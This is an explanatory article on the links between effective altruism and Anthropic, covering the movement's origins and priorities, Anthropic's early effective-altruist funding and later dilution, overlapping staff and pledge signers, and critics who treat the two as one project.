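# Effective altruism and Anthropic: their ties and how outsiders see them

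## Effective altruism, Anthropic and why they are named together

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. It took shape in the late 2000s among philosophers and donors who wanted charity to save more lives per dollar. Anthropic is a San Francisco company that trains some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and sells them under the name Claude. People name the two together because part of the EA movement has worked for years on the dangers of advanced AI, and because several of Anthropic's founders, early investors and employees had ties to the movement.

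In 2026 the association between effective altruism and Anthropic became political. The US Defense Department posted "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", and The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* dates the open quarrel between the movement and the Trump administration from that post. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has placed EA-linked organisations in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI rules, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Effective altruism began with a focus on poverty, though anyone who learned the term from this quarrel would naturally think it was a doctrine about AI.

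### A movement about giving

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made the founding argument for effective altruism in 1972. Most people agree that they should save a drowning child even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argued that they should therefore also give up larger comforts to save lives in distant countries, because distance makes no moral difference. His argument did not settle where the money should go. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit jobs in finance to work on that question, and founded GiveWell to study how much good particular charities do. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman explains in The Standard's *Effective Altruism* that earlier attempts to rate charities had concentrated on overhead and executive pay.

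Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started Giving What We Can in November 2009. It had 23 founding members and close to 10,000 members fifteen years later (Giving What We Can, 2024). Infobae reported that almost 11,500 people in 120 countries had signed its promise, now called the 10% Pledge, by November 2026. Signers promise to give at least a tenth of what they earn, until they retire, to "whichever organisations can most effectively use it to improve the lives of others" (Giving What We Can, *Pledge Information*). Each signer chooses the organisations. Signing shows generosity and some sympathy with the approach, but it doesn't show that the signer identifies with the effective altruism movement, so the number of Anthropic employees on the list should not be read as the number of effective altruists at the company.

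80,000 Hours, an advice service named after the rough length of a working life, applied the same reasoning to careers. One early answer was "earning to give", which means making as much money as possible in order to donate it. Sam Bankman-Fried became the best-known example. He said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested early in Anthropic, and was sentenced in 2024 to 25 years in prison for fraud. AP's *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement* quotes Amy Schiller, a fundraiser and academic who objects to the idea itself. She argues that earning to give excuses any profitable activity so long as the right people redistribute the proceeds, and that the activity may create the very problems charities then have to solve. Her objection also applies to Anthropic, whose founders have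 promised to give away most of the wealth they make from AI.

Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grantmaker, began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists global health, animals, AI safety and the effective altruism community among the recipients.

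That list is surprising for a movement that started with a thought experiment about saving a drowning child. What MacAskill told Mounk in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* may help explain it. He said that hardly anyone disputes the principle of doing good effectively, and that the real disagreements are about which causes, charities and careers follow from it.

### How malaria nets led to AI

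GiveWell at first compared charities. Effective altruists went on to compare whole problems, and settled on three tests. Scale is how much harm a problem causes or could cause. Neglect is how little work and money already go to it, on the reasoning that the first million dollars usually achieves more than the hundredth million. Tractability is how far extra work would reduce the harm. Malaria does well on scale and very well on tractability, because bed nets are cheap and they work. Factory farming affects enormous numbers of animals and draws little charitable money. Advanced AI has the largest scale of all if it could kill everyone or take control away from humanity. Hardly anyone was working on that danger when effective altruists first took it up, but its tractability was doubtful.

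Some arithmetic shows why the comparison was so persuasive. Members of Giving What We Can had given $8.6 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough to save about 2,000 lives on GiveWell's estimates, according to University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges*. That is roughly $4,300 a life. If a research programme lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, a purely illustrative figure, the expected benefit would be 8,000 of the roughly eight billion lives at stake today. Saving 8,000 lives at the malaria charity's rate would cost about $34 million. A programme that achieved the reduction for less would therefore save more lives per dollar in expectation, even without counting future people.

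The comparison depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which is a judgement because researchers cannot run a trial on extinction as they can on whether nets prevent malaria deaths. Someone who thinks one in a billion is closer to the truth would calculate that the same $34 million saves eight lives. Much of the disagreement within the movement over AI versus global health is about how far to trust such estimates.

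Longtermists hold that effects on the very long-term future matter most when deciding how to do good. On this view, extinction would be especially bad because it would kill everyone now alive and also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Ord argued in his book *The Precipice* that extinction risk should be a top priority. In the movement's own 2022 survey, 46% of respondents agreed that the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. People can worry about AI without being longtermists, since anyone who expects dangerous systems within ten years can fear for people already born. In the 2024 survey, though, respondents who rated AI risk highly also tended to want more resources for the long term.

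The worry about AI came largely from rationalism, an online community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and shares many members with effective altruism. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. In 2014, Giving What We Can widened its pledge to include the newer causes. The pledge had committed signers to fighting poverty in developing countries. The new wording referred to improving the lives of others, which also covered animals and catastrophic risks. Some members opposed the change, fearing that it would dilute what the organisation stood for.

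Ord has given his own money to both the old cause and the new one. Matthews reported in *This man has donated at least 10% of his salary to charity* that by 2020 Ord had given £126,128, over a quarter of his earnings, to charities that fight global poverty. He gave the advances and royalties from *The Precipice*, more than £150,000, to groups working on the long-term future.

### What effective altruists put first

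The movement turned only partly to AI. The EA Survey is a recurring poll of people in the movement. In 2024, about 1,850 respondents rated how much priority various causes deserved, and they could give more than one cause the highest rating.

| Cause | Share who called it a top priority, 2024 |
|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% |
| Animal welfare | 21% |
| Biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons) | 15% |

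AI and global health were each placed in the top two of the five grades by roughly 70% of survey respondents. Asked to divide up the movement's resources, respondents gave on average about 37% to people alive now, 35% to the long-term future (including global catastrophes) and 24% to animals.

Priorities varied with engagement, which the averages don't show. People who described themselves as highly engaged in the movement gave 38.9% to long-term causes and 29.6% to helping people now, while the less engaged gave 29.7% and 45.8%. Journalists and officials probably meet the highly engaged more often, which may be one reason outsiders take the movement to be about AI. The sample includes only people who chose to answer, so the figures are a fair guide to the movement's active members but a weaker one to everyone who has signed a pledge.

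Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, concedes that AI safety now gets the most emphasis. But he told eNCA that it would be false to equate AI safety with effective altruism, because global health and development has received much more money for many years. Robinson has an interest in saying so, but an estimate of the movement's 2019 spending supports him for that year, with global health receiving a larger share than members polled in 2023 would have given it. Singer went further, telling AP that AI safety is one element of the movement and, in his view, not the majority one.

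### The company, and the puzzle

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. They were led by Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and feared that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They set the firm up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. It released Claude in early 2023. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic listed on Nasdaq at a value of about $1.5 trillion, the first frontier company (one that trains models at or near the highest level of capability) to sell its shares to the public, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). In the prospectus, quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic IPO live updates* (2026),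 the founders told investors that they aim to "help humankind chart a safe course through this technological evolution".

People who warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic are building it, and others who share their fear have paid for the work or hope to receive its profits. Vox asked in 2023 whether a company like Anthropic makes AI safer than it would otherwise be or only more powerful. Anthropic's founders answer that safety researchers need the most advanced models to experiment on. The question had become more pressing by September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Days later Amodei himself published an essay arguing that the mounting risks called for a slowdown, but the company still went public that November.

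### Ideas, people, money and control

Outsiders who say that Anthropic "is" effective altruist may have any of four ties in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

Shared ideas are the weakest evidence of ties between effective altruism and Anthropic, though they are the easiest to find. Anthropic's founders and many effective altruists believe that advanced AI could do enormous harm and that careful technical work can reduce the danger. But Yudkowsky was warning of that harm before the movement took shape, and a person can reach both conclusions without ever meeting an effective altruist.

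Effective altruism and Anthropic have people in common. Dario Amodei signed the pledge in 2010, while still a student. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and now also works at Anthropic. These ties don't establish what any one person believes today, and Dario Amodei says he is not part of the movement.

Wealthy people close to the movement invested in Anthropic when it was small, and money may soon move the other way. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity and that organisations in the movement expect some of it. Transformer has a stake in this too, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving. The direction of the money matters because an early investor might hope to influence the company, while a charity hoping for a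 grant has a reason to criticise it less.

Control means the power to choose directors, set policy or stop a product. Effective altruism has no leader, and Robinson's centre supports the movement without directing it, so nobody can give Anthropic orders on the movement's behalf. Anyone who claims that the movement controls Anthropic has to name particular people, identify the powers they hold at the company, and point to some sign that they use those powers for the movement's ends.

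Both critics and defenders use facts about one tie between effective altruism and Anthropic to draw conclusions about another. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) calls the company "basically an EA organization" on the grounds that Amodei, its chief executive, was among the first effective altruists, and concludes that the listing will send billions of dollars to the movement. The conclusion about money could well be right even if the description of the company is wrong, because rich employees can give to whatever they like. Defenders make the opposite mistake when they answer a question about money or staff by pointing out that Amodei does not call himself an effective altruist.

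Torres argues that Anthropic and effective altruism are one project, while Amodei and Anthropic maintain that they are separate. Effective altruists also disagree about Anthropic's effect on safety. Its supporters among them think that having safety-minded people at the frontier reduces the danger, while its opponents think that another strong competitor speeds up the race and increases it. The editors of The Economist, who are not effective altruists, lean towards the opponents' view in *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, published in Hindustan Times. They write that the movement has probably accelerated the technology by helping to create more AI companies. Whether the company and the movement are one project is a separate question from whether Anthropic makes AI safer, so a person can think the two are entirely separate and still believe that Anthropic should never have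 existed.

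## Effective altruist money in Anthropic's early funding

Anthropic raised $704 million from private investors in its first sixteen months, most of it from people with ties to effective altruism. By the time the company filed to go public in October 2026, it had raised about 200 times as much. Nearly all of the additional money came from technology companies, investment funds and other commercial investors.

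### Two rounds before there was a product

In May 2021, Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million in its Series A funding round (Anthropic 2021). Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who co-founded Skype, led the round. The other named investors were James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Anthropic did not say how much each of them invested. It planned to spend the money on research that needs a lot of computing power, to build large models that people could steer, interpret and rely on. Dario Amodei said the company expected to focus on research for the time being.

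The Series B raised $580 million, almost five times as much as the Series A. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reports that Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX led the round, which it dates to 29 April 2022. Anthropic listed Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research as the other participants. Ellison ran Alameda Research, the trading firm that Bankman-Fried owned alongside FTX, and Singh was FTX's head of engineering, so half of the six named investors came from one business group. Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time and no product to sell.

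FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). If all of that went into the Series B, as the size of the round suggests, FTX supplied 86% of the round and other investors supplied the remaining $80 million. Bankman-Fried provided far more than Tallinn or Moskovitz could have, but he had no part in the founding round, and Anthropic had been doing research for a year before he invested. People who list the three together as the effective altruists behind Anthropic tend to overlook these differences.

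### How close the investors were to the movement

Bankman-Fried had the strongest tie to effective altruism of the three when he invested. He was a public advocate of the movement and one of its largest donors. His $500 million was the largest investment in Anthropic linked to effective altruism, but it is less clear that it was effective altruist money. At least some of it belonged to FTX customers he had defrauded, who had never agreed to back an AI company. The bankruptcy estate later sold the Anthropic shares to pay them back.

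Moskovitz's tie to effective altruism is about as strong and has lasted much longer. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Forbes India's *Change agents* traces the couple's early interest in AI to their embrace of effective altruism, though Tuna told the magazine that she prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label". In 2021, Anthropic named Moskovitz himself, not the grantmaker, as the investor. That distinction is real in law but matters less when asking whose convictions were behind the money.

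It is harder to say whether Tallinn belongs to the effective altruism movement. He became worried about AI after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he helped found two organisations that work on threats to human survival, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. People in the movement count him among its largest funders. But someone worried only about AI could have made all the same gifts, without any interest in comparing causes such as malaria nets and farm animal welfare. It is safest to call him a major funder of work on AI risk, a cause that effective altruists and rationalists share.

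The Center for Emerging Risk Research, since renamed Polaris Ventures, funds work on the long-term risks of new technology, which puts it close to the longtermist part of effective altruism. Without evidence that Schmidt or McClave has ties to the movement, it seems fair to count them as outsiders.

### Why they backed an untested company

In 2021, Anthropic had experienced founders and a research plan but no customers. Tuna told Forbes India that her husband invested "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money". The couple had already given $1 million to the Future of Life Institute and, in 2017, $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit, both times hoping to make AI less dangerous. A donor who had funded OpenAI for that reason might reasonably also have funded a company started by people who had left OpenAI over safety.

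Effective altruists' habit of thinking in expected value also made such a bet easier to justify. Ordinary investors need some prospect of profit, but someone who thinks AI could kill everyone can consider the money well spent even if they expect to lose it all, as long as the research might lower the danger.

Buying shares had a practical advantage over making a grant. Research on large models needs more computing power than charities can usually pay for. The Series B alone was nearly as large as Tuna and Moskovitz's total giving in fiscal 2025, which Forbes India puts at more than $600 million. An investor may also get the money back with a profit and can then spend it on other safety work. Profit may also have been a motive in itself. Bankman-Fried's firms bought stakes in many start-ups, most of which had nothing to do with preventing catastrophe.

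Tallinn has conceded that critics are right to ask why someone who fears AI would invest in it, although he denies that the technology would have arrived much later without him. His concession rests on a branch of decision theory in which people choose as though they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. One investor who stays away may change nothing, because somebody else will supply the money. But if every safety-minded investor had stayed away in 2021 and 2022, Anthropic would have had to find most of its first $704 million elsewhere.

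### What the shares let the investors decide

FTX bought non-voting shares in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried could profit if the company succeeded, but his $500 million investment gave him no vote on its directors or policies. He may have had some informal influence, as any investor of that size might, but the shares gave him no means of enforcing it.

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, outsiders did not know that its Anthropic shares carried no votes. In *If FTX is liquidated who ends up controlling Anthropic*, a discussion on the effective altruism movement's online forum, one participant pointed out that the answer depended almost entirely on governing documents that Anthropic had not published. The participant wrote that the shares might be non-voting and that the documents might also restrict who could buy them. The worry was sensible, because if the shares had carried votes, the bankruptcy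 court would have been selling the highest bidder a say in a frontier company and not just a financial asset.

Less is known about the Series A. Anthropic's announcement gave neither the price of the shares nor their voting terms, so it doesn't show what Tallinn and Moskovitz could decide in the early years. Any votes they had then would count for little now, because the seven founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

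### Where the stakes went

FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024. Fortune reports that they sold for $884 million and that the proceeds went towards repaying customers who had lost money in the collapse. The estate appears to have sold the shares in more than one block, so the full proceeds may have been higher. Even $884 million was 77% more than FTX had paid about two years earlier. The forum participant who discussed the shares after the collapse had guessed that the estate would struggle to recover close to what FTX had paid.

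The buyers were institutions, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), a reconstruction of the company's finances for Augment, which deals in the shares of private companies. So the largest effective altruist investment in Anthropic left the movement's hands entirely. It produced no donations for effective altruist charities, and Bankman-Fried's fraud damaged the movement's reputation. The investment also leaves him with no stake in Anthropic, which went public in 2026.

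A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna told The New York Times that the couple had moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit personally, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Tuna had told Forbes India that the transfer would let them put any "significant financial return" back into philanthropy and would dispel the impression of a conflict of interest.

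It isn't entirely clear which nonprofit holds the shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* quotes Moskovitz as saying they are "entirely in our foundation", which would ordinarily mean Good Ventures. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not go to his organisation. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing does not confirm Moskovitz's statement, because it groups private holdings into broad categories without naming Anthropic.

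The size of the stake is also uncertain. Forbes estimated its worth at $500 million in mid-November 2025, a little under 0.3% of the company at Anthropic's September valuation of $183 billion. Protos reports that Forbes later put the upper limit at 0.8%. At the listing value of about $1.5 trillion, 0.3% would be worth about $4.5 billion and 0.8% about $12 billion. Based on the couple's own statements, the transfer removes their personal financial interest in Anthropic, but the causes they support still stand to receive more if the shares rise.

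Tallinn remains an investor, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Neither his holding nor that of the former Center for Emerging Risk Research is public, because the prospectus does not individually name technology companies, funds and asset managers with less than 5% of the shares. The only significant shareholders it discloses are Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### How much of the capital was theirs

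Anthropic never published each investor's contribution, but the known figures set limits on the effective altruist share of its early capital. The Series A and B together raised $704 million, of which FTX supplied $500 million, or 71%. The full effective altruist share must be higher, because Tallinn led the first round and Moskovitz joined it, but below 100%, because Schmidt and McClave also invested. If other investors with ties to the movement supplied half of the remaining $204 million, which is only a guess, the share would be 86%.

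The table extends the same two limits to later funding, as other investors arrive. The lower limit counts only FTX's money, while the upper limit counts all the money from the first two rounds, including Schmidt's and McClave's. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* dates the next large round to May 2023, when the venture capital firm Spark Capital led a $450 million investment that included Google. Amazon committed up to $4 billion that September. By the time Anthropic published its prospectus, it had raised a total of $141.1 billion since its founding, according to Mint.

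| Capital counted | Total | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A and Series B, to April 2022 | $0.70 billion | 71% | 100% |
| With the round of May 2023 | $1.15 billion | 43% | 61% |
| With Amazon's first commitment, September 2023 | $5.15 billion | 10% | 14% |
| All capital raised before the listing | $141.1 billion | 0.35% | 0.5% |

The two middle rows include only the rounds just described and treat Amazon's full commitment as if it were paid at once. The table also assumes that investors tied to the movement put in nothing after 2022. Tallinn or others may have bought more shares later, but they would have had to invest another $700 million to bring the final figure even to 1%.

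Investors with ties to effective altruism had supplied most of Anthropic's capital in the spring of 2022, but by the autumn of 2023 Amazon alone had promised several times their total investment. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, Amazon has since put in at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Spark Capital is a much smaller investor, but the $777 million it has reportedly invested over several rounds is more than Anthropic raised in total in its first two.

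A dollar invested in 2022 arguably should not count the same as one invested in 2026, because early investors took more risk and received a larger part of the company in return. Smalera puts the FTX estate's holding at roughly 8%. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so the new investors received about 6.7% of the company. If Smalera's figure is right, FTX's $500 million bought more of Anthropic than $65 billion did four years later. The 0.5% in the table therefore shows where the money came from but very little about who came to own the company.

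Ownership has also moved away from the movement's early backers. FTX no longer owns any shares, the couple's nonprofit holds at most 0.8%, and Tallinn's stake is undisclosed. Asianet Newsable calculated that Amazon would own about 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing and Alphabet about 13.7%. Describing Anthropic in 2026 as "funded by effective altruists" is therefore misleading on either measure. Employees and founders with links to the movement also own shares, but they received them for building the company, not for funding it.

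The early money may still have mattered more than any later sum, because without it Anthropic might have failed in its second year, before it could raise $65 billion. At least one rich investor from outside the movement, Schmidt, took part in the Series A. It is much less certain that outsiders would have put $500 million into a group of 40 researchers without a product in April 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months later, and commercial investors have competed to buy into AI companies ever since.

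## People who belong to both

By the time Anthropic went public, effective altruists had supplied only a small fraction of its capital, but people with ties to the movement still held some of its most important jobs. Among these ties, a recent change of job is better evidence of what someone believes now than a promise they made as a student in 2010. Critics often mention marriages and shared houses, but these are harder to interpret.

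### Early promises and statements

Two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer, talked about how to give effectively before effective altruism had a name. As doctoral students, they shared a car to an event run by an academic fellowship. Kaplan recalled in 2025 that they spent the ride discussing the idea of "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good", according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

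In 2010 Amodei became the 43rd person to sign what is now the 10% Pledge. The Greek news site Madata reports that he wrote at the time that giving away a significant part of his income was a fundamental part of his mission to make the world better. That year he also wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog explaining how he had decided to give $10,000 to VillageReach, which Infobae describes as an organisation that improves access to vaccines.

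The pledge still covered only poverty at that point, and the movement did not adopt the name "effective altruism" until late 2011. Amodei's signature is good evidence that he took charity research seriously as a student, but not that he shared the views on AI that many effective altruists later came to hold.

Two more of the seven founders have signed: Tom Brown, who oversees the company's computing infrastructure, and Jack Clark, its former head of policy. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO* describes their careers. Amanda Askell, who wrote the principles that guide Claude's behaviour, was the 67th signatory. She and Daniela Amodei now play down the company's connection with the movement.

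The plainest statement came from Ben Mann, an early member of Anthropic's staff, who published a blog post in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Transformer calls him a co-founder, though he isn't one of the seven people Anthropic counts as founders. His post is a more direct claim to belong to the movement than a signature on the pledge. But he wrote it two years before Anthropic existed, and Bankman-Fried's fraud has since given many people a reason to drop the label, though they may keep most of the beliefs.

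### Careers that crossed over

Holden Karnofsky has the strongest career ties to both effective altruism and Anthropic. He co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and spent well over a decade building effective altruism's main institutions. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and then led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of its central safety documents, which contains the company's own rules on which safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. Anthropic announced the new version in February 2026.

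Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written about the risks of AI while at Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to work on Claude's character.

These moves are better evidence than old signatures because they are recent and because people give up something to make them. Evidently Anthropic values what Karnofsky and Carlsmith learned in the movement's organisations, and both men think the company is worth working for. That doesn't mean the movement placed them there. Like an accountant who leaves her firm to work for one of its clients, they may bring old habits and friendships with them, but they now work for Anthropic.

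Staff counts leave out some well-connected people. For example, several of the trustees who can elect most of Anthropic's board made their careers in effective altruist organisations but are not employees.

### Marriages and shared houses

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. They were already engaged in 2017, when Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI. So that readers could judge whether these ties had affected its decision, Open Philanthropy disclosed the engagement and the fact that Karnofsky shared a house with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, another AI researcher. It also disclosed that both housemates worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions.

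The disclosure shows that the head of the movement's largest grantmaker knew Anthropic's future chief executive well years before the company existed. They lived together and had plenty of chances to talk about AI, but that doesn't show who persuaded whom, or whether either would have made different decisions if they had lived apart.

Askell's former marriage to William MacAskill is even weaker evidence. She had her own reasons for signing the pledge, and what she has written and signed is a better guide to her beliefs than her former husband's career.

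### About 1% of the staff

The Wall Street Journal found at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees among the pledge's signatories, according to Infobae. Takvim's *Anthropic kurucuları hisselerinin yüzde 80'ini ayırdı!* (2026) gives the same figure and description. Madata, however, includes investors in the group, and if that is right, fewer than 50 of them may have worked at the company. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports in *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* that the Financial Times counted more than 60 current and former employees.

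Fifty or 60 signatories would be about 1% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. Transformer had guessed early in 2026 that dozens of employees, if not hundreds, had signed, and the newspapers' counts support "dozens".

Madata, which draws on the Journal's report, describes Amodei as typical of Anthropic. That is almost defensible for the founders, since three of the seven have signed, but it is plainly wrong for the staff as a whole.

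Even so, 1% is a high share for such an unusual promise. Around 11,500 of the world's eight billion people have signed the pledge, or about one in 700,000. Anthropic's employees are mostly well-paid graduates in rich countries, who are more likely than most people to have heard of the pledge and to be able to afford it, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. Among signatories, only about one in 200 has ever worked for Anthropic.

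### Why the true share could be higher or lower

The 1% figure divides the newspapers' count of 50 signatories, which includes former staff, by 5,300 current employees. According to Takvim, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September 2026, is on the list. If ten of the 50 have left, the share among current staff is about 0.75%.

The count may also include people who are not effective altruists. One commenter on *Giving What We Can*, a discussion on the movement's forum, thought anyone could legitimately sign "outside of any direct EA framework".

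The number of signatories probably understates the number of effective altruists at Anthropic. Signatories can keep their names off the public list, and many effective altruists never sign, some because they can't spare a tenth of their income and others because they see their work as their contribution. Nobody knows what proportion of the effective altruists at Anthropic have signed, but the table shows how much the answer matters. For simplicity, it assumes that all 50 to 60 signatories are effective altruists who still work at the company.

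| Proportion of Anthropic's effective altruists who have signed | Effective altruists at the company | Share of 5,300 staff |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 to 60 | about 1% |
| One in three | 150 to 180 | about 3% |
| One in ten | 500 to 600 | about 10% |

If only one in ten employees has signed, about nine in ten are outside the movement. One employee who identifies as an effective altruist, and knows many colleagues who do, has described Anthropic as far closer to the movement than almost any other large company, but much less close than the organisations the movement runs.

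### Founders count for more than new recruits

A headcount counts a founder and last month's recruit equally, which is misleading in a company that has grown so fast. Anthropic grew from about 40 employees in April 2022 to just over 800 in the spring of 2025, according to Financial Express and The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. At least five in six of today's employees have therefore joined since the spring of 2025, when Anthropic was already a large business with a successful product.

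Four of today's known signatories, the three founders and Askell, were already at Anthropic in April 2022. They made up a tenth of the staff, ten times the share that all the signatories make up now. If Brown and Clark had signed by then, a tenth is the minimum, because other early employees may also have signed.

Early employees also tended to stay. SignalFire, an investment firm, found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Google DeepMind kept 78% on the same measure, so loyalty to effective altruism is not needed to explain Anthropic's figure. But the figure means that newcomers with different habits have mostly not replaced the people who set Anthropic's habits when it was small.

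Some signatories hold unusually influential posts. Madata names Avital Balwit, Dario Amodei's chief of staff, as one of them. According to a June 2026 Fortune headline, the chief of staff is the only person who reports directly to Amodei, and everyone else reports to his sister. Askell's work affects how Claude answers everyone who uses it. One person in a job like that can shape the company more than dozens of new engineers, whether or not effective altruism influences their work.

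### Thirty people at a conference

Conference registrations allow a rough comparison between Anthropic and its rivals, which the pledge counts don't. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs combined.

Distance explains some of the gap, because Google DeepMind is based in London. But it can't explain OpenAI's small number, since OpenAI, like Anthropic, is based in San Francisco. So the comparison is decent evidence that Anthropic has closer ties to the movement than other frontier companies do.

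Conference attendance is much weaker evidence of how many effective altruists Anthropic employs. Registering takes far less commitment than pledging a tenth of one's income, and people can attend out of curiosity or to see friends. Many committed effective altruists will also have missed it. Three of the Anthropic employees there were recruiters, presumably there to hire, which suggests that the company sees the movement as a good place to find staff.

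### How the overlap arose

Anthropic could attract effective altruists without planning to. When it began in 2021, few people in the world worked full-time on making advanced AI safe. Many of them knew each other, lived in the same shared houses around San Francisco, went to the same conferences and often depended on the same funders. Researchers who wanted to test safety ideas on the most capable models had to join one of the few companies that trained them, and Anthropic presented itself as the company built for that purpose.

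New companies tend to hire through their founders' social networks. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that "a lot of our employees are socially integrated into the AI safety community", according to Transformer. That community overlaps heavily with effective altruism but also includes rationalists and academics who have had little to do with it.

Career advice also led people from effective altruism to Anthropic. 80,000 Hours has for years ranked AI risk among the most important problems to work on. It has named Anthropic as a place to do safety research and listed the company's vacancies on its job board, though it has also warned readers that some jobs at AI companies may do harm by speeding up the technology. The listings help Anthropic recruit from the movement, but anyone can use the job board, so a person who found work through it isn't necessarily an effective altruist.

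Accounts differ on why these recruits joined. Madata writes that many of the signatories were earning to give. Infobae reports that many of Anthropic's first employees believed that developing AI safely was the most important thing they could do with their careers. Infobae's explanation fits the early years better. In 2022 Anthropic had no product, and a talented programmer who mainly wanted to earn money for charity had safer options in finance. Earning to give is a more plausible motive for people who joined later, once the shares were obviously valuable.

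Most of Anthropic's growth probably had little to do with effective altruism. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave Google DeepMind for it. SignalFire's researchers thought part of this was the appeal of a "hot new startup". Younger AI researchers often choose by mission when salaries are similar, according to TechRepublic, but an engineer can like Anthropic's emphasis on safety without being part of the effective altruism movement.

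### Does most of the movement's AI safety talent work there?

Some rationalists say that more than half of the AI safety talent in effective altruism now works at Anthropic. The claim goes back to one person who had counted names in spreadsheets over several years and estimated the share at about 55%, giving more weight to people he considered more talented. Others doubted the estimate, especially if the total includes people who work on policy and other non-technical questions.

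The estimate depends heavily on who does the counting, because that person has to decide which researchers are effective altruists and whether an engineer who stops customers from misusing Claude counts as working on safety. Weighting people by talent makes the result almost impossible to check. Two well-informed people could agree on whom to include and still reach very different percentages because they disagreed about how good a few dozen researchers were.

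Without the weighting, if 1,000 effective altruists worked on AI safety worldwide (a number chosen only for illustration), the claim would require more than 500 of them to be at Anthropic. That would be nearly a tenth of the company's staff, as in the bottom row of the table. This is possible, but the pledge and conference counts are far from enough to establish it. It is easier to believe that Anthropic employs more of the movement's technical safety researchers than any other organisation, because so many of its rivals' staff stayed away from the conference and few other places can offer such models to study.

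People who argue about the overlap often confuse the share of the movement's researchers who work at Anthropic with the share of Anthropic's staff who belong to the movement. Suppose effective altruism had 600 AI safety researchers and Anthropic employed 300 of them. Those 300 would be half of the movement's experts on AI safety but less than 6% of Anthropic's staff. The movement would have good reason to worry about its independence, since half of the people it relied on to judge AI companies would draw their salaries from one of them. Most people at Anthropic, however, could do their jobs without ever meeting an effective altruist.

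## Critics who see Anthropic and effective altruism as one project

Critics on the political right argue that effective altruists spread fear of AI, that legislators respond with strict rules, and that the rules protect Anthropic from its competitors. On this view, the company and the movement are working on one project. Critics on the left agree that talk of extinction serves AI companies, but they want tougher regulation and think the talk distracts from harm that AI already does.

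### David Sacks and regulatory capture

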